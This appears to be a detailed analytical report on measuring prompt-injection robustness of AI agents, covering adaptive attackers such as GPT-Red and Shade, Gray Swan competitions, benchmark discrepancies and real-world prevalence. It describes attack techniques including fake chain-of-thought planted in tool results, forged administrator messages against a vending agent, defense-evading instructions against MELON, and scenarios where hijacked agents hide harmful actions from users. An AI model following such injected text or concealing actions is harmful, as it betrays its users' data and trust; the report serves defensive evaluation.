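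The testers used different tasks from the ones the attacks were written on, so the attacks can't have worked only by exploiting details of those original tasks. They also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the chat app Slack. Reporting only the strongest attack may inflate the 81% a little, but that can't explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

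CAISI also measured the effect of repetition by trying each attack 25 times, for five attacker goals ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Repetition added 23 percentage points, compared with 70 from new attacks, though it had less room to raise the rate because it started from 57%.

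### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same idea to published defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. It needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers found this approach unreliable for language models.
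- A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that proposes attacks and receives a score for each. Training then makes it more likely to produce attacks like those that scored well.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, much as a breeder selects plants.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

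For each defense, the researchers chose the attacker they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results for the automated attackers. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend mainly against jailbreaks, and the others mainly against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | over 95% |
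| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to block attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | Search | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | over 90% |
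| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second run | Search | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The tests also differ between defenses, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the filters. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

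Attacks on the MELON defense show how much it helps an attacker to know the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarize what the tools returned. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON treats the calls as coming from planted text. A search attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. Once it had full knowledge of MELON, the attacker started telling the agent to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarizing, which raised the success rate to 95%.

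These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. For example, the search attacker could see how confident a filter was about each attempt, so it could tell which changes were helping even while every attempt failed. Nasr and colleagues also allowed a lot of computing, since they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

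As a group, people did even better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the search attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time. The human figure combines the attempts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the program.

Three of the broken defenses used a model trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on fixed attacks also failed. Creating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the types of attack used. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with language models.

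### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's paper describes each round:

1. The training system picks a task, such as searching a company's files, and a defender model to do it.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text of the tool result.
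3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. The feedback can include everything the defender did, how likely it was to produce each token, and comments from judge models. GPT-Red revises the draft as often as it likes within its budget, then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them.
5. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
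6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Training adjusts both models to make the behavior that earned rewards more likely.

The defender has to complete the task because otherwise it could earn full marks by ignoring everything its tools return.

The rules in step 4 come from a threat model, which states what the attacker controls. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a few files that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as one search result or a downloaded market report. It can't change the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. Without these limits, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things that no real attacker could reach. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's usual format.

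OpenAI used several defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With several models that were strong in different ways, it had to find each one's weaknesses. In one run against nine defenders, attacks developed for one model often failed on another. When OpenAI trained the attacker while keeping the defenders fixed, the attacker did well against the model it had practiced on but worse against others.

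Early in self-play, the attacker mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders learned to resist these, it moved on to more complex attacks, including the Fake Chain-of-Thought attack, which imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In one example, GPT-Red planted fake reasoning about an invented policy in a search result, concluding that the agent should run a command to send data out. The defender treated this as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

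### Learning compared with repetition

To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, OpenAI tested an attacker with no special training in two ways. The attacker made the same number of attempts at each case, either independently or one after another, seeing the result each time. It broke more cases when it saw the results, and the gap grew as the number of attempts rose.

An attacker that learns from its scores may also learn to exploit errors in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's direct tests, the system message told the model not to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A fixed set of attacks will hit such an error only by accident, but a learning attacker can find it and exploit it repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for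 this reason.

### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public attack competition held in late 2025. These scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement.

Some of this advantage came from access to the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

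Two differences may explain why this result seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, whose human attackers beat the search program. GPT-Red is a much stronger program, and the two studies measured people's success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted the combined successes of hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper describes its measure as an average success rate, so it probably doesn't credit people with every scenario that any one of them broke.

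GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI first gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. Against the real agent, GPT-Red forged details that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Monitoring the real machine for failed attempts would have done little to stop this, because GPT-Red did most of its practice in the simulation.

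GPT-Red's training helped it attack a coding agent mainly on harder tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft scenarios and let each model carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The evidence is modest, since there were only ten scenarios and three runs each.

### Does the training help against other attackers?

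GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9% of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's paper.

The 95.9% comes from a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI collected from an earlier training run. GPT-5.6 resists those attacks, but an attacker who developed new fake reasoning against GPT-5.6 itself might succeed more often. The low success rates of GPT-Red's direct and indirect attacks are stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 can resist an adaptive attacker, because GPT-Red could adapt to the model.

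Training on one attacker's output may also protect a model only against that attacker. OpenAI checked for this with several kinds of material that it kept out of GPT-5.6's training:

- It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half.
- It set aside one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left out agentic coding completely.
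- It tried attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition.

On the first two kinds, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. The rates were not higher partly because OpenAI had picked the strongest attacks for testing. OpenAI also says that errors in the labels and grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible. The result suggests that training on weak attacks helps against stronger ones and in new settings, but many attacks still succeeded.

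None of the human attacks worked on GPT-5.6. One appeared to succeed, but OpenAI checked it and found a grading error. The attacks came from a different source, as a test of this problem requires. But they were a fixed set written before the model existed, so the result doesn't measure how well people could attack GPT-5.6 if they had time to study it.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also trained against GPT-Red, suggest that some of the protection is specific to that attacker. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded on 0.21% of attempts. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, which implies a rate of at least 0.57% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's. The scenarios also differ, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap. Still, a very low success rate for GPT-Red does not set an upper limit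 for other attackers.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same benchmark was 27.0%, so Astra improved against outside attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against jailbreak attackers that adapt over several messages. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. This is good evidence that Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attackers, although the tests used jailbreaks rather than text planted in a tool result.

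### Shade and its stronger version

Gray Swan's Shade, the attacker in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers. The table compares the older version with the stronger one Anthropic first reported in September 2026, on the same coding scenarios and without probes.

| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
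|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison because it had no fallbacks. With the stronger attacker, its attempt-level attack success rate rose about 65-fold with thinking and about 270-fold without. Testing with only the older attacker would have missed that the stronger one succeeded twice as often when thinking was off. The older attacker succeeded slightly less often in that setting.

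The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one. A buyer choosing between them for coding based on the older results would have picked the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

The stronger attacker succeeded in at least 36 of the 40 scenarios against every model, so the scenario-level success rate can no longer distinguish the models, though the attempt-level rate still can. Anthropic plans to use this attacker for its main coding test from now on.

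### Too harsh or too lenient?

Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than real attacks, partly because Shade practices on the test scenarios. An attack could succeed by exploiting a detail of one scenario that would never occur in a user's work. The attacker OpenAI trained in 2025 for its browser agent had a different advantage, since it could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users.

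Attackers may have less need to know the exact scenario than this argument implies. CAISI's attacks worked on tasks that the testers had set aside and in environments the attacks weren't written for. GPT-Red broke the real vending machine agent after practicing on an imitation. Many companies also use the same few agent products, so an attacker can often buy one and practice on it.

The tests may also be too lenient, because the attackers practiced on older Claude models. Attacks are often less effective when used on another model, as the run with nine defenders showed. Anthropic has seen a similar pattern on Gray Swan's benchmark, where models that people attacked in the competitions usually do worse because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic now reports results only for models that the competitors didn't target. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the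 rates don't show how well those models resist attacks tailored to them.

It isn't clear which of these errors is larger. Testers could find out by training an attacker against the newest model on half of the scenarios and testing it on the other half. Running an attacker trained on older models on that second half would show how much less effective attacks become when they are moved to a new model. Letting the newer attacker train on the second half as well would show how much it gains from training on the test scenarios. CAISI's test avoided both errors by using attacks written for the tested model on tasks set aside beforehand, but that model dates from 2024.

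## What do public attack competitions show, and why do rates for the same model disagree?

In two large competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, people succeeded at least once against every model they attacked, though only about 3% of their attempts worked. Later benchmarks reuse the best attacks from such competitions, and their attack success rates for the same model can differ a lot. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% on one version of a benchmark and 27.0% on the next, while the rate for Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Rates differ mainly because testers choose different attacks, count different outcomes as successes, and set up the model differently.

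### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition that began in March 2025. Participants attacked agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and the agents ran on 22 models in rotation. Each agent had rules to follow. For example, a medical clerk agent was not allowed to reveal one patient's records to another, and a drug seller agent was not allowed to charge more than the legal price for insulin. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An AI system judged the attacks, and government experts decided appeals.

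Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives a much higher average rate of 12.7% (27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones). It divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, and one session could apparently contain several attempts.

Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the successful attacks. It filtered them with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. The maximum was 4,840, so at least 97% of the pairs must have produced a successful attack. Nearly every model therefore failed at least once in nearly every scenario, even though the success rate per attempt was low.

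The researchers then ran the benchmark on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attack broke each model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks broke most models in nearly all scenarios. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. One template, which needed only a new harmful request each time, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

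This is the benchmark behind the 63% figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired as too easy for its models.

### A competition for hidden attacks

Gray Swan's next competition, held in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. There were 41 scenarios: 18 for tool use, 15 for coding and eight for computer use. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a file, and knew which harmful action to cause.

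The attack also had to stay hidden, so it counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted the five-star review they asked for.

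In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model judged the answer. The judge gave up to three scores from 0 to 10, and the answer had to pass a threshold of 7 on each. The researchers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the rates somewhat.

Users can often open a log of everything the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. Dziemian (2026) concludes in a summary for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that developers must protect users, who can't defend themselves against an attack they can't see. Gray Swan sells that kind of protection, but the conclusion is sound for attacks that leave no trace in the agent's answer.

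Counting an attack as successful only if the agent also hides the harmful action lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times as high as Opus 4.5's when concealment is required, but only about eight times as high when it isn't. The rates that require concealment matter most when a user who learned of the action could undo the damage. They matter less when the agent has already sent a private file to a stranger, because finding out doesn't help the user much.

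### Rates by model and setting

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate and Opus 4.5 the lowest. Between them were Kimi K2 at 4.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus 4.5 in 13. (The results exclude four scenarios from a trial round.)

Across all models, 4.82% of attempts succeeded in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. The order differed for some models. Attacks on Gemini and Opus 4.5 succeeded most often in computer use, at 16.2% and 1.1% respectively. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding rates were lower because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data.

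Anthropic, whose Claude models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. But participants saw only random names for the models, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so it is unlikely that Claude did well because fewer people attacked it.

The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, and Dziemian saw no sign of a plateau. The rise may not reflect newly discovered weaknesses, because participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minor edits. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it in the benchmark data. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates depend heavily on a small group.

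Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about the target than most real attackers would. But the rates also depend on the attackers' skill, and OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than people in a copy of this competition.

### Transfer and capability

The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5.

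An attacker who can break the most robust model therefore has a good chance of breaking the others, while practicing on a weak model helps much less. But participants may have tried the same text on several models during the competition, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Each attack also ran only once per model, and many failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken.

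More capable models were only slightly more robust. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (−0.31), and with 13 models, that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Zou and colleagues found a similarly weak link in 2025, and both studies suggest that a developer's training methods affect robustness more than general ability does.

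### How the current benchmark works

Gray Swan has since run more competitions and used them to build the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic and OpenAI both cite. The benchmark consists of attacks that worked on many of the models in the competition, with duplicates removed. The version Anthropic used in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The September version had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI reported results on 1,810 attacks two days later.

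The table gives results from September. Both companies have since released newer models.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source | Attacks in that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic, September 1 | 1,804 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic, September 1 | 1,804 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic, September 1 | 1,804 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September 3 | 1,810 |
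| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic, September 1 | 1,804 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September 3 | 1,810 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. The score is an average over 37 scenarios, so a single scenario can change it by up to 2.7 percentage points. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are only 0.7 points apart, and their results come from slightly different sets of attacks. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Sol is far too large to come from one scenario.

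### Different attacks

The July and September versions differ mainly in their attacks and scenarios. If Opus 5 still scored 2.0% on the 28 old scenarios, it must have averaged about 13.5% on the nine new ones to reach 4.8% overall. The same calculation gives Sol about 49% on the new scenarios, assuming OpenAI's version had the same 37. Both models did worse, so the new scenarios were probably harder.

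In September, a fallback also sent some of Opus 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8, which had scored 5.5% in July. Anthropic found no harm from fallbacks on this benchmark, but its figures were for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, not Opus 5. Sol may also have changed, because OpenAI updated it in August and warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model.

These changes affect how large the gap between companies looks. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers were ten times as likely to break Sol as Opus 5. In the September figures, the ratio was less than six, although both models' rates had risen.

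The choice of attacks can reverse the ranking of models. The next table compares the three GPT-5.6 models on Gray Swan's benchmark and in OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, using figures from Anthropic and TechRepublic.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-Red, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol was the most robust of the three models against Gray Swan's attacks and the least robust against GPT-Red's. The number of attempts can't explain this, because it was the same for all three models within each test. Gray Swan used the same human-written attacks on every model, while GPT-Red could adapt to each one, which may explain the difference. OpenAI had also trained all three on GPT-Red's attacks, which may have brought their rates close together.

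A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%, but the results for Terra and Luna suggest that the match is a coincidence.

Gray Swan's tests produced three different single-attempt attack success rates for Opus 4.5. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, including those by beginners. When the researchers reran only attacks that had already worked on some model, 2.5% succeeded. On the older ART benchmark, the rate was 4.7%, according to The Decoder. The ART rate probably also includes direct attacks, and attacks there didn't have to hide the harm to count as successful, so the selection of attacks that had already worked is not the only reason the rates differ.

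Some testers look for attacks with high success rates. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, generates attacks from real incidents and places them in long business tasks. PromptArmor advertises leading success rates against models from every major developer. Such a benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but its rates shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Models that attackers practiced on

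A model can do worse on a benchmark when participants wrote some of the attacks for it. In the rerun of 2,679 attacks, Opus 4.5's rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been about 1.7% or lower.

This makes much less difference for a weak model, because attacks written for other models also work on it. The effect therefore penalizes the most robust models most in relative terms.

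In July, Anthropic warned that the benchmark result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable because the model had been a target in the competition. In September, Gray Swan left out models that had been targets, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks that it could not have used fairly before. This also removes most of the comparability problem, but perhaps not all of it. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so attacks written for one model may work unusually well on its successor.

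The same effect makes progress harder to judge. In the rerun, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but it also had an advantage because nobody had written any of the attacks for it.

### Safeguards on or off

Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off any filters, so that the competition would measure the models themselves. Later tests were less consistent in their use of safeguards. Other companies' models may have had protections that the Claude models lacked. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't specify the safeguards for Sol in the same comparison.

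Astra's improvement over Sol, from 27.0% to 8.5%, may therefore come partly from safeguards. OpenAI's own indirect test also showed a large improvement, so safeguards probably don't explain all of it. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to run the benchmark on both models with and without safeguards.

### The mislabeled thinking setting

Anthropic's July results for Shade "without thinking" were wrong because the Claude 5 models could still think in those runs. Anthropic published corrected results in September.

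The table shows the share of computer-use attacks that succeeded without probes.

| Model and label | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 6.04% | 4.86% |

With thinking off, the correction raised Opus 5's attack success rate about ninefold. The September tests also introduced fallbacks, but these are unlikely to explain the increase because they also applied with thinking on, where the rate stayed very low.

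The correction lowered Sonnet 5's attack success rate, which is surprising because the July runs had let the model think, and thinking otherwise seems to help it. Those runs used adaptive thinking, where the model adjusts how much it thinks, so it may have thought very little. Anthropic doesn't explain the result. Since the error made Sonnet 5 look less safe, readers can't correct the old figures by assuming that it always made models look safer.

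The error doesn't explain why Opus 5's benchmark score rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, because Anthropic lists both results as using extended thinking. But thinking could cause confusion about the 2025 indirect competition's results, because the organizers turned it off for most models and left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they later reran attacks on Kimi K2 both with and without thinking, 30% succeeded with it and 35% without.

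### Different ways of counting

In the indirect prompt injection competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and either figure could correctly be reported as the success rate.

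Other competitions measure the share of participants who eventually find a successful attack. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 217 active participants tried 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. These percentages don't show how many attempts the participants needed.

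A contest with only one scenario can give a very different impression, because a model can resist thousands of attacks in one scenario and still be vulnerable in another. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, with explicit instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands from emails. About 6,000 attempts failed. This is encouraging for that setup, but in the larger competition, participants failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios and succeeded in the other 13. Willison warns against relying on the challenge's result where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

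Companies also differ in what they publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat found only one prompt injection score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on connectors, and no published results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

### A checklist for reading a published rate

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and did another model answer some of the requests?
- Who wrote the attacks, and did the testers keep all of them or only the most effective?
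- Could the attackers practice on this model or a close relative?
- Did the agent have to hide the harmful action for the attack to count?
- Is the rate a share of attempts, submissions, scenarios or people, and how many tries did the attacker get?
- Which safeguards were on, and did every model in the comparison have similar ones?
- Was thinking on, and did the testers check that the setting worked?
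- How many scenarios were there, and could one or two of them account for the difference?

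## What do the measured rates say about risk in real use?

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works in a test, where the tester has usually made sure that the agent sees it. The risk in real use also depends on how often agents encounter attacks, what they are allowed to do, and how quickly someone notices. In late 2025, researchers found injections on only about eight in a million public web pages, and many of those were harmless. But one injection in February 2026 led to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered coding tool.

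### From a success rate to expected harm

Suppose agents carry out $N$ tasks and read an average of $e$ attacks per task. If a share $s$ of those attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim an average of $L$, the expected loss is

$$N \times e \times s \times L.$$

Most tests measure only the success rate, $s$. If $s$ is 0.1%, one million encounters with attacks lead to about 1,000 hijacked agents. The total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100 if the encounters are independent, but it could be much higher or lower if all the agents read the same text.

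The number of tasks it takes for agents to encounter a million attacks depends on how common attacks are. It takes a billion tasks if one in 1,000 includes an attack, but only 10 million if one in ten does.

The damage from 1,000 hijacks depends mostly on what the agents can do. Suppose 990 of the hijacked agents can only write replies, and each bad reply costs the user $10. The other ten can make payments, and each loses $5,000. The total loss is about $60,000, more than 80% of it from those ten agents. Halving the attack success rate would save about $30,000, while removing the ten agents' permission to pay would save almost $50,000, even if attackers still hijacked all ten.

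The number of hijacked agents also depends on how quickly the provider responds. If the million encounters are spread evenly over 100 days, attackers hijack about ten agents a day, so a provider that recognizes the attack and blocks it after two days limits the total to about 20. Blocking works well if every agent is reading the same text, but blocking one text does little if attackers are using 1,000 different ones.

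### How common attacks are on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 hosts.

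Site operators had written about 81% of these injections, sometimes to stop AI systems from using their content or to detect bots. Many weren't attempts to steal anything. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. At least 45% of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that reads only the page itself would never see those.

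The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarize the pages. Closed models such as GPT followed the injection in 0.6% of trials, and small open models in 4.2%. Injections worked best when the researchers gave the model only the page's plain text, because that removed the code showing that the instruction was hidden from human readers. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

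Together, these figures suggest roughly what would happen if an agent running on a closed model read a billion random web pages. It would come across about 8,000 injections and follow about 50, many of which would only make it produce nonsense. This estimate has large gaps. Agents don't choose pages at random, and an agent with tools may react differently from a model writing a summary. The search could also have missed injections that were disguised, written in other languages or worded in unfamiliar ways. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and contains no private email, where an attacker can choose a particular victim.

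Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and reported the results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and finished with human review. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data. Others were instructions to delete the user's files, though Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to work. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published.

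Google also found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections were, so the increase could be from a very small number. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI makes attacks cheaper to prepare.

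Reports from the summer of 2026 fit that forecast. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, that contain hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. Both are evidence that people are trying to use injection for crime, but neither shows how often they succeed. If the number of attacks agents meet grows tenfold while the success rate halves, there will still be five times as many hijacks.

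### Attacks on current models and a live agent

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a one-week bug bounty. Expert attackers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which models they were attacking. Each person could submit at most one successful attack against each model in each scenario. The Claude models ran with high thinking effort but without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while other companies' models ran in their normal public configuration.

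The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against the Claude models.

| Model | All scenarios | Coding | Tool use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the weakest model in the contest had a rate of 14.29%.

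Contestants could study current models and change their attacks, but they attacked test scenarios, not real users' accounts. The limit of one success per person also keeps the rates down, because a contestant who found a text that worked had to move on to another scenario or model. A criminal can send the same text to thousands of agents.

Anthropic calls the contest results a lower bound on how robust its deployed products are, because those products have additional safeguards. That is reasonable for attackers like the ones in the contest, but a stronger attacker could succeed more often. Shade's 7.03% success rate in coding against Opus 4.8, also measured without safeguards, is 17 times the contest's rate for the same model, although the scenarios were different.

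OpenAI's vending-machine test is more direct evidence about real systems, because GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against a live agent. By design, GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the model and harness. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

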